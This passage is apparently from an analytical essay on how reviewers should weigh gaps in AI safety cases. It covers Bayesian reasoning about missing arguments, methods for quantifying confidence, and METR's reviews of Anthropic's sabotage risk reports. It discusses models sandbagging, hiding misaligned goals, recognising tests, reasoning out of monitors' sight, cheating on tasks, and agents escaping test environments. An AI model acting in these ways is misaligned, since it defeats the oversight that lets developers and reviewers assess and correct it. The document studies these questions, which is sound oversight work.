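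Seven of the 12 safety frameworks that SaferAI rated left out internal audit. If safety cases left it out as often, the omission could raise a 20% baseline chance that a system is unsafe to 34% at most. Because SaferAI rated so few frameworks, one or two new ones could shift that limit noticeably.

A gap that only one developer has can be much stronger evidence. To use invented figures, suppose that 8% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones have a certain gap. Finding it raises the risk that a system is unsafe from 20% to 56%. But if another gap appears in 10% of both safe and unsafe systems, perhaps because a few developers organise their documents differently, finding it leaves the risk at 20%. When a gap is unusual, the reviewer should find out why other developers don't have it. The gap is much more worrying if they all ran a two-day test that this developer skipped than if they all used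 the same template.

A reviewer who counts gaps across developers can't detect a danger that all their systems share. If every developer leaves out an argument that would be easy to make for a safe system, the likeliest explanation may be that none of the systems is safe. The reviewer should then raise the baseline estimate of risk for all of them. The shared gap gives no reason to single out one developer, but it isn't otherwise reassuring.

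### Keeping score

Reviewers could gradually replace these guesses with data by writing down their predictions and checking them later. For each gap, a reviewer would record how likely a safe system and an unsafe system each were to have it, and the resulting estimate of danger. Greenblatt similarly suggests that people who disagree with him write down in advance what evidence would change their minds.

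It is hard to know what to check the predictions against, because catastrophes are too rare to be useful. Suppose a developer claims a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for each of 100 systems, and the true risk for each is 1%. Every system is unsafe by the developer's own standard, yet there is a 37% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe. Gohar and colleagues' list of fallacies includes a smaller version of this problem, the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. A drone that fails once in every 50 flights on average still has a 13% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure.

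The drug data suggest a more practical outcome to track, which is how the developer eventually closes the gap. It might rewrite the document, produce new evidence about the same system, change the system, or never close the gap. If the developer supplies a sound argument without changing the system, the gap was probably a false alarm. Finding this out would usually take months rather than decades. Somebody other than the original reviewer should judge whether the new argument is sound, so that reviewers don't check their own work. The records also have to include the gaps that nobody closes, or they will be as one-sided as the FDA's first batch of letters.

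A common way to score such predictions is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), then average the results. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a reviewer gives an 80% chance that developers will close each of ten gaps without changing their systems, and they close six this way. The reviewer scores 0.28, slightly worse than always answering 50%. If this pattern continued over many more gaps, it would show that the reviewer was too ready to excuse gaps.

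Scores can mislead when the reviewer's decision affects the outcome. A blocked system can't cause an accident in use, so a reviewer who blocks the most worrying systems will see accidents only from those that looked safe. To judge whether a blocked system was safe, the reviewer has to rely on later tests or on what the developer does next.

Testing whether reviewers can find faults is easier. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would try to pick out the fallacious arguments from a set, and the researchers would score their answers. Such trials give quick results because the researchers already know which arguments are fallacious. They can't show whether a fallacy makes a system more likely to be dangerous. But if reviewers miss most of the fallacies, false-alarm rates based on their judgments would be unreliable, whatever those judgments were compared with.

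### Whether the incidents of 2026 count as outcomes

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents that developers were testing reached real systems outside their test environments. These incidents alone can't supply the missing data on outcomes. Checking only those developers' earlier risk documents to see which gaps were warning signs would leave out developers that had similar gaps and no incident, which is also the problem with accident inquiries.

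An incident can count for or against an earlier document only if the document made a claim about that model, setting and kind of harm. DeepMind's scheming case concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an incident involving another company's agents can't settle whether the case's top claim was true. If a safety case covers only deployment, an escape during testing reveals a risk the case left out but doesn't refute its claims.

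The incident also has to involve the kind of harm that the claim covers. A developer that claims less than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe has not claimed that its agents will never enter a computer system without permission. Such an incident may still be good evidence that the risk is higher than the developer thought, especially if the safety case relied on the test environment to contain the agents. To count the incident fairly in a score, a reviewer would need an investigation that connects it to a particular claim, and a prediction about that claim made before the incident. If either is missing, the reviewer can use the incident to revise the baseline risk for similar systems, but shouldn't count it in anyone's score.

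## Combining several gaps

Reviews usually find more than one gap. A reviewer who has estimated a likelihood ratio for each gap can multiply the ratios only if the gaps are independent both among safe systems and among unsafe ones, meaning that within each group, one gap doesn't make another more or less likely. Gaps in a single safety case rarely meet this condition, because the same organisation left them all.

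### Why the ratios don't multiply

The competence model, in which a gap depends on both the system's safety and the developer's skill at arguing, shows how large the error can be. Suppose competence and safety are independent, the baseline risk is 30%, and the competence prior is 0.5 (these figures are again invented). One gap has a likelihood ratio of 1.68 and raises the risk to 42%. If a reviewer finds five gaps and multiplies their ratios, the combined ratio is about 13.5 and the risk rises to 85%.

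That calculation treats the developer's competence as if someone tossed a new coin for each argument. But the developer is either competent or not, and this affects all five arguments. If competence is the only other thing linking the gaps, then

P(five gaps | safe) = 0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.295

P(five gaps | unsafe) = 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.682

The likelihood ratio is only 2.3, and the risk is 50%. Counting 1,000 systems shows why:

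| | Systems | Systems with all five gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, competent developer | 350 | 0 |
| Safe, developer not competent | 350 | 207 |
| Unsafe, competent developer | 150 | 89 |
| Unsafe, developer not competent | 150 | 116 |

One or two gaps make a competent developer with a safe system unlikely, and five rule it out. The other three combinations of developer and system usually produce gaps, so further gaps do little to distinguish between them. The second gap multiplies the odds of danger by 1.2, and the fifth by only 1.03. Meanwhile, the probability that the developer is competent falls from 50% to 22%, so a long list of gaps mostly shows that the developer argues badly.

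The size of the error depends on the competence prior:

| Competence prior | Risk after one gap | After five, multiplying the ratios | After five, with shared competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 99% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 85% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 45% | 38% |

Several gaps from a developer with an excellent record are still alarming, because incompetence was an unlikely explanation to begin with.

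A strong argument lowers the risk less when it appears alongside gaps. With a competence prior of 0.5, a strong argument by itself would lower the risk from 30% to 7%. After four gaps have raised the risk to 49%, the same argument lowers it only to 41%. It is still evidence of safety, but it also suggests that the developer can argue well, which makes it less likely that the gaps are due to poor arguing.

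The model probably links the gaps too closely, since a developer may be good at designing tests and bad at analysing threats. If three of the five gaps concern tests and two concern threats, and the developer's skill in one area is independent of its skill in the other, the ratios for the two groups are 2.15 and 2.01. Their product is 4.3, which gives a risk of 65%.

Several gaps can share a cause, such as a deadline or a legal department that removes anything commercially sensitive. The shared cause can also be a fact about the system. If a developer deleted five arguments because they relied on a test that went badly, the five gaps are strong evidence of danger, but of one bad result, not five. A single doubt can also appear many times on a reviewer's list. For example, the suspicion that a model underperformed on purpose weakens the evidence from every test of its abilities.

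To group the gaps, a reviewer can ask of each pair whether knowing why the developer left one would make the other unsurprising. If so, the two belong in the same group. The reviewer should estimate one ratio for each group and multiply only between groups. A rebutting defeater about the system, such as a test in which the model disabled a monitor, usually belongs in its own group because the model's behavior doesn't depend on how well the developer writes.

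### Where the gap sits in the argument

The number of gaps also matters less than what depends on them. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes several ways in which smaller claims can support a larger one. Some claims separately support the same conclusion. Others each cover a different part of the risk, such as one hazard. In a third arrangement, each claim builds on the one before, and the conclusion depends on all of them.

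Their example of separate lines of evidence is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which engineers support with testing and automated code analysis. If the engineers are 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from the analysis, and the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Without the analysis, the doubt would be 5%, ten times as much, but the claim would still have good support.

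In one example from an AI safety case, the claims build on each other. The developer promises to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. To do so, it has to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, update the safety case within another five days, and take the system offline within one more. If the argument about detection is missing, the arguments for the other two steps can't support the promise, however good they are.

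DeepMind's scheming case contains both arrangements. If DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both stealth and situational awareness, a weak test of one ability could have mattered less because the test of the other could also have supported the conclusion. But both sets of tests rely on the premise that a scheming model would need these abilities to cause severe harm. If that premise is false, even perfect tests can't support the conclusion.

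A gap's false-alarm rate also depends on its position in the case. A developer with one convincing line of support may see no reason to develop a second, so many safe systems will lack the second line. The developer has much more reason to supply a step that the whole case needs, so if that step is feasible, its absence is stronger evidence of danger than the absence of a spare argument.

### When extra support helps less than expected

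Separate lines of support often share a weakness. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety system that should fail fewer than one in 1,000 times when it is needed. One line of support, or "leg", is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is verification, a formal check that the program matches its specification. The tests are misleading if the oracle, which decides whether each test passed, is wrong. Verification is misleading if the specification is wrong. A mistake in the specification makes a mistake in the oracle more likely, so both legs can fail together.

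In one example, either leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, testing alone leaves a 7.4% doubt and adding verification reduces it only to 6.2%, so the absence of verification from that safety case would have added very little to a reviewer's doubt.

They also found that adding good evidence can lower confidence. In this example, an expert starts out 80% confident in the claim. Verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. But with both, the expert is only 96.7% confident.

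The expert in this example thinks that the program almost certainly has some fault, even if it rarely causes a failure. If the specification is right, verification would almost always catch the fault, so the program has less than a 1% chance of passing. In the model, the program always passes if the specification is wrong. A pass therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If it is wrong, the oracle is probably wrong too, and the 10,006 tests may have missed failures. A *failed* verification would have slightly increased confidence in the claim, because under these assumptions it would prove that the specification was right.

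Littlewood and Wright admit that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they don't claim that the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They did find many examples in which a second leg helped. Their model leaves out staff competence, which could link the legs further.

An AI developer could run into the same problem. Suppose a model passes every test in a set of honesty tests, when even well-behaved models usually fail some of them. A reviewer might suspect that the model recognised the tests, and so trust its earlier results less. Reviewers therefore can't assume that filling a gap would have made a safety case more convincing.

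### Turning an argument into a number

Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Most start with a number for each piece of evidence or basic assumption, then combine the numbers step by step up to the top claim. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Bloomfield and Rushby show this with three claims in which a reviewer has confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

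| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All needed, links between them unknown (worst case) | 55% |
| All needed, independent | 61% |
| All needed, each building on the last | 76% |
| Each covers an equal part of the risk | 85% |
| Separate lines that overlap completely | 90% |
| Separate lines with independent doubts | 99.7% |

The 76% also uses their figures for how confident the reviewer would be in each later claim if the earlier ones were true.

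If every claim in a safety case is necessary, confidence in its conclusion falls quickly as the case gets longer. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried two rules for combining confidence in such claims on a small piece of a case about AI and cyberattacks. The piece had seven components, and 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. By the same arithmetic, a case with 100 components would require about 99.95% confidence in each. The researchers doubted that anyone could reach such levels when the components include predictions about the future, though they thought separate lines of support might help.

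Their figures for the promise to withdraw a dangerous function were much lower: 48% for detecting an attack, 81% for updating the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline. Multiplying these gives 22%. A more cautious rule, which adds up the doubts, gives zero. Bloomfield and Rushby later argued that 22% is exactly right, because each figure is already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

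Neither answer is an estimate of danger. A 22% chance that the developer would withdraw a dangerous function within a week doesn't imply a 78% chance of a catastrophe, since there may be no attack, or a slower response may be enough. Definitions of confidence also differ. Bloomfield and Rushby define it as the probability that a claim is true, whereas for Barrett and colleagues a confidence of zero means the argument has no chance of adequately supporting the claim. By the second definition, a claim with no argument has zero confidence even if it is very probably true.

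Barrett and colleagues also used language models instead of human experts to supply the starting probabilities. They wanted a process that others could repeat and inspect, but repeating an estimate doesn't show that it is accurate. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, though trying to do so could improve a safety case.

### What the methods do with missing evidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques. They slightly changed the inventors' examples and checked whether the answers still made sense. For nine techniques, at least one changed example gave an implausible result. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or adapt.

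Six of the methods let good evidence hide evidence that was missing or unfavourable. One of these scores how sufficient the evidence is, from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and reasonable evidence about each, and the score was 0.801. They then replaced the evidence about one hazard with evidence they rated as almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.765. When they grouped 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.079.

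A reviewer should respond in almost the opposite way when only one of 21 hazards lacks a good argument. The 20 good arguments show that the developer knows how to write one, so incompetence is a poor explanation for the gap. If the hazards are separate, good evidence about the other 20 can't make up for the gap.

Another method gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when analysts were 85% confident that their list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86.4% when they were only 0.1% confident. In a third method, analysts assess a list of hazards by answering questions such as whether they have information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long record of incompetence, one of whom checks the other's work. That record counts as information on their competence, so the method can give very high confidence in their list.

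These examples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they fail in normal use. But the evidence in their favour is thin. Researchers compared one method's answers with the judgements of 31 master's students. The two differed by about as much as a student's own judgements did when the student judged the same argument twice. However, the researchers seem to have used the same judgements to adjust the method and to test it. For another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their opinion is not a test of the method.

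Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests of a method: different people should get similar answers from it, rearranging an acceptable argument shouldn't change the answer much, and systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important, because a method that always reported "medium" would pass the other two.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the criticism by calculating confidence only after reviewers have dealt with every defeater and judged the argument logically sound. A claim with almost worthless evidence would fail that review, so they would never calculate an overall score that could conceal it. They also multiply confidence in the combined claims by confidence in the conditions on which the step depends. With 90% confidence that the engineers have controlled each listed hazard and 85% that the list is complete, their method gives 76.5%. If confidence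 that the list is complete were 0.1%, the result would be less than 0.1%, although they would already have rejected the argument.

This is a sensible way to deal with obvious gaps, but it leaves the hardest judgement to people. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20 claims about different hazards, with 95% confidence in 19 of them and 60% in the other. If the hazards matter equally, their formula gives an average of about 93%, which still hides the weak claim. They recommend also using the harsher rules to draw attention to cases like this.

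Their formulas can also understate confidence. In the example of unreachable code, they suppose that a reviewer is only 90% confident that testing and analysis are independent enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get about 89.5%. But testing alone gave 95% confidence, and would still do so if the two overlapped completely.

This method gives no number for an incomplete safety case, which is the larger problem for a reviewer who has found a gap. Having no number is right when judging how well the case supports its claim, but the reviewer still has to estimate the danger separately.

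### When to give a grade instead

Bloomfield and Rushby use words rather than numbers to rate most of the doubts that remain in a finished safety case. A doubt is *significant* if it poses too much risk by itself, in which case the developer has to deal with it. It is *minor* if it is acceptable alone but many like it might not be. A group of minor doubts is *manageable* if their combined risk is acceptable, and doubts are *negligible* if even a large number wouldn't matter. They suggest that ten warnings from an automated code checker that need human review might be acceptable, but not 100.

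The scale keeps good arguments from hiding a bad gap, because one significant doubt is enough to keep the case from being accepted. It also avoids suggesting more precision than the reviewer has. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, managers before the Challenger disaster relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty, while engineers had serious concerns that they hadn't expressed as numbers. Words can mislead too, as when people interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. A grade therefore needs a definition that everyone has seen.

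Numbers are most useful when a reviewer has real frequencies or wants to see how much an assumption matters. A grade is better when the result depends mainly on how the gaps are linked and nobody knows how they are. The reviewer can check how much the link matters by calculating the result twice, once assuming the gaps are independent and once assuming they share a cause. For the five gaps in the competence model, this gives 85% and 50%, so reporting only one figure would be misleading.

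A reviewer could instead call a likelihood ratio below 2 weak evidence of danger, from 2 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. These boundaries are arbitrary, but anyone can check a grade against them. The five gaps are moderate evidence if they share one or two causes. They are strong evidence only if all five are independent, which seems unlikely for five arguments from one developer. A grade of "moderate, assuming that the gaps share one or two causes" is therefore more useful than a percentage, because it states the assumption that another reviewer would want to question.

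## Asking the developer and weighing the reply

A reviewer can grade the gaps in a safety case without knowing why they are there, but the developer usually knows, so the reviewer should ask before settling on an estimate of danger. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had little chance to do this. METR has had much more contact with Anthropic while reviewing its risk reports, and has published some of the changes that the company's answers led to.

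### Why a reply can reveal more than the gap

In an earlier example with invented figures, 28 of 70 safe systems and 27 of 30 unsafe ones lacked an argument. Suppose a reviewer asks the developers of all 55 for it and gives them two months. The replies, also invented, are:

| | Missing at first | Sound argument after the request | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Unsafe systems | 27 | 3 | 24 |
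| Share that are unsafe | 49% | 13% | 77% |

Most developers of safe systems who left the argument out were short of time or didn't know that anyone wanted it, and a request deals with both. After a request, the share of safe systems without the argument falls from 40% to 10%, while the share of unsafe ones falls only from 90% to 80%. A gap that remains after a request therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, compared with 2.25 for a gap that nobody has asked about. A good reply lowers the estimated probability that the system is unsafe to well below the 30% baseline.

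An empty reply, like the original gap, is little evidence that a system is unsafe if few developers with safe systems could have supplied the argument. A developer that left a gap because it argues badly may fail to fill it for the same reason. The reviewer can partly avoid this problem by asking for facts instead of arguments. Looking up how many test runs a person checked takes much less skill than writing a convincing analysis of how a model might deceive its testers. Precise questions are also harder to dodge. A developer asked for "more evidence of safety" can choose what to send, but a question about the number of test runs checked has one right answer.

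Asking in confidence also helps, because the developer can no longer object that competitors or attackers would read the answer. If it still refuses to answer a reviewer who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, there are fewer innocent explanations for the refusal.

### METR's questions about Claude Opus 4

In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. After two months of questions and revisions, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low.

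METR saw the unredacted report, an internal Anthropic team's draft review, and samples of test data. It then asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions. One was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, a possibility that DeepMind's scheming case had left open. Another was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

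Anthropic first replied that training had put a negligible amount of pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. A model penalised for writing about bad behaviour may learn to stop writing about it without learning to stop doing it. Anthropic's case relied partly on people and software noticing suspicious reasoning, so its corrected answer strengthened an undercutting defeater. The company revised parts of the report as a result.

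The exchange is also evidence about Anthropic. Its first answer was wrong, which is a reason to doubt other answers that nobody followed up. But it corrected the mistake even though this somewhat weakened its own argument, which suggests candour.

METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a mistake could easily go unnoticed in a single interview. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

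METR sorts its objections by severity. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the report's main conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. An earlier version of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the published issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

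### METR's questions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions, one for the report as METR received it on 11 February and one for a revision that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR again saw the redacted passages, and it asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points. It describes what it learned from some of the correspondence:

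| Subject | What Anthropic told METR | Effect on METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training tasks reward seeking power | More results from an automated scan of the tasks, and a basic human check of the 4% that the scan missed | A significant issue became minor |
| Whether the model's written reasoning mentions its cheating | It generally does | METR dropped a minor issue |
| A test of carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed | The experiments had flaws, and the model's true performance was probably lower | Slightly less worry about the model, but slightly less trust in Anthropic's other experiments |
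| How much had changed since Opus 4.5 | Details of the changes in scale and training | Opus 4.5's behaviour couldn't give strong assurance about Opus 4.6 |

Only the first two replies were entirely favorable to Anthropic. The third was reassuring about the model but reflected badly on the testing. The fourth, together with METR's own measurements, weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. A developer that answered only to win approval would have had reason to withhold the third and fourth replies, so their inclusion makes the reassuring ones more believable.

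METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and received the revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous aims, although other stages of training might also produce them. Anthropic closed these gaps by editing the report, without changing Opus 4.6, so they were probably false alarms about the model. METR had agreed with the main conclusion before the edits, and its confidence doesn't appear to have depended on them.

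### Arguments that stayed weak

METR gives each claim separate ratings for how clearly Anthropic presents the evidence, how well the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR believes it. METR can therefore accept a claim that has weak support. For example, METR found significant problems in the argument that it would be very difficult for Opus 4.6 to take ambitious harmful actions under Anthropic's safeguards, but agreed with the claim.

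METR was less sure that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of these tests used artificial scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave. METR expected that models could recognise such scenarios, a problem that researchers call evaluation awareness. It thought it could learn little from the results unless Anthropic studied how often this happened and how it affected the model's behaviour. METR rated its view of the claim as "uncertain". The same weakness made it less confident about three of the eight routes to catastrophe in the report.

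METR had raised evaluation awareness in its review of Opus 4 as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. How much this continuing gap should worry reviewers depends on what they asked for. Probably no developer can prove that a model never behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. But measuring how often a model recognises tests is a more modest request, and a developer would have much less excuse for refusing to try.

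METR also had some direct evidence from measuring which tasks the model could do. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of runs used different software and different checks for cheating. METR didn't treat the cheating as a strong sign of dangerous goals, but thought that if Anthropic's assessment had missed this kind of behaviour, it might have missed something worse.

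The other major weakness was in the argument about what Opus 4.6 could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which, it said, none of 16 employees believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But three had originally answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had changed their answers or had been thinking of a different threshold.

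More questions, asked for a later review, made the survey look even weaker. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic could count only 15 negative answers. The most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought there was a 45% chance would have counted as a "no". The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule the ability out. A reader of the published summary could have missed all of this, which is a good reason to ask for the original questions even when a result looks clear.

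### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusions despite these weaknesses because it had other reasons to believe them. For Opus 4, it cited experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited abilities. For Opus 4.6, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities, though it didn't say how much less.

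Evidence from outside the report mattered even more in the later review, which METR published in May. Anthropic claimed very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because Opus 4.6 had by then been public for months with no credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of research.

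METR adds that without this evidence it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. That is a sensible way to test a gap in the argument. Since METR didn't need to do this, nobody found out whether Anthropic could have supplied a sound argument. That uncertainty hardly matters for Opus 4.6, but it would matter for a stronger model without a public record. Anthropic already had such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the report didn't cover.

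### What weeks without an accident can show

Engineers who study software reliability have a standard way to learn from operation without failures. Suppose that a system causes severe incidents at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−λt). A reviewer starts with a probability for each possible rate, multiplies it by this number, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

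P(λ | no incidents in *t* years) ∝ P(λ) × e^(−λt)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If severe incidents are rare, e^(−λt) stays close to 1 for a long time and the probabilities barely change. A few quiet weeks can rule out only a system that would cause incidents often. With an invented baseline risk of 30%, and safe systems that practically never cause a severe incident, eight quiet weeks have the following effect:

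| Severe incidents per year if the system is unsafe | Chance of eight quiet weeks | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 86% | 27% |
| 10 | 21% | 8% |

A reviewer with no idea of the incident rate might treat every value as equally likely. After *t* years without an incident, the chance of a further *s* years without one is then *t*/(*t* + *s*). After eight weeks without an incident, the chance of eight more is 50%, and the chance of another year is 13%. To become 95% confident from operation alone that the rate is below one in 1,000 years, this reviewer would need about 3,000 years without an incident.

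Most reviewers know more than this about an AI model, so these figures are too pessimistic. But if a reviewer is confident after eight weeks that catastrophes are extremely rare, nearly all of that confidence must come from something other than those eight weeks. Some of it can come from experience with earlier models if the new model is similar enough to them, though METR doubted that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were.

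A popular model builds up a long record quickly because it handles many conversations at once, but that record offers limited reassurance because the model will go on to have just as many more. By the same formula, a billion conversations without a severe incident give an even chance that the next billion will pass without one. Ordinary conversations also can't show what a model would do with a rare opportunity, such as the chance to tamper with its successor's training.

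Somebody must also notice the incidents. At the time of the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic monitored about 10% of its staff's use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If an unsafe model caused ten severe incidents a year but monitoring caught only one in ten, eight weeks without a report would lower the risk only to 27%, instead of 8%. Sabotage may be even harder to spot, because a model could plant a flaw in software months before the flaw does any harm. In 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, so that finding none would be stronger evidence.

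The lack of dramatic demonstrations is better evidence than the lack of accidents. Many people try to get the most out of a new model and have good reason to publicise any success. If Opus 4.6 could automate a field of research, somebody would probably have shown it within months. The absence of such a demonstration supports METR's conclusion about research automation much more than the claim that Opus 4.6 has no hidden aims.

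Evidence from deployment also arrives too late to justify the deployment. METR could use it because Opus 4.6 was already public, but a reviewer deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have had it. Several of the 2026 incidents began in testing, so a public record free of incidents wouldn't have ruled out that kind of accident either.

### What readers have to take on trust

Asking in confidence gives the reviewer better evidence, but readers can't check it. This was a modest problem for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, because METR thought the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. It became a serious problem with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a much deeper study published in November 2026. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

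Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR partly made up for this by listing the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer might have read it differently. A reader who can't see the evidence has to judge METR's competence and honesty, much as a reviewer has to judge a developer's.

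METR has some independence from AI companies. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies have given it free access to models. It also needs their permission to see internal evidence, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Anthropic could veto both of METR's Opus 4.6 reviews, though METR hopes to replace vetoes with a right to redact. A secret veto would make any favourable review much less convincing, because readers would never learn of the unfavourable ones. But METR was free to tell people that it was reviewing the reports, so readers could have suspected a veto if no review had followed.

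METR's published criticism is the best evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is based on a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. Outside readers would have struggled to find this weakness without METR's greater access.

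### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic has partly carried out its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

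Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report, but needs permission to publish. A reader should check the terms of a review before giving it much weight, since "embedded evaluator" and "outside reviewer" can describe very different arrangements.

Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it has more to lose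 from an unfavourable finding than a non-profit that takes no fees, though developers choose their evaluators regardless of who pays.

OpenAI's progress is less clear. NDTV cites an October Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations. The same account mentions no comparable arrangement at OpenAI.

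METR's autumn reviews did not test the new system. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report and was done under older terms that included a veto. McCandlish says the November study, which began well before September, was also separate from the embedded evaluators.

METR's new access still excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that Opus 4 didn't do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it wrote, where it might reason without leaving a trace. An evaluator who can't see a model's architecture may have to take the developer's word for this.

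## From belief to decision

Once the developer has replied, the reviewer has an estimate of how likely the system is to be unsafe, but still has to recommend whether anyone should use it. The recommendation also depends on how much people would gain from a safe system and lose from an unsafe one.

### The threshold for use

Let *p* be the probability that the system is unsafe, B the benefit of using it if it is safe, and L the loss from using it if it is unsafe. If leaving it unused counts as zero, using it is worthwhile on average when

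(1 − *p*) × B > *p* × L

Rearranging this gives the threshold, the probability of danger below which use is worthwhile:

*p* < B / (B + L)

If L is 99 times B, the threshold is 1%.

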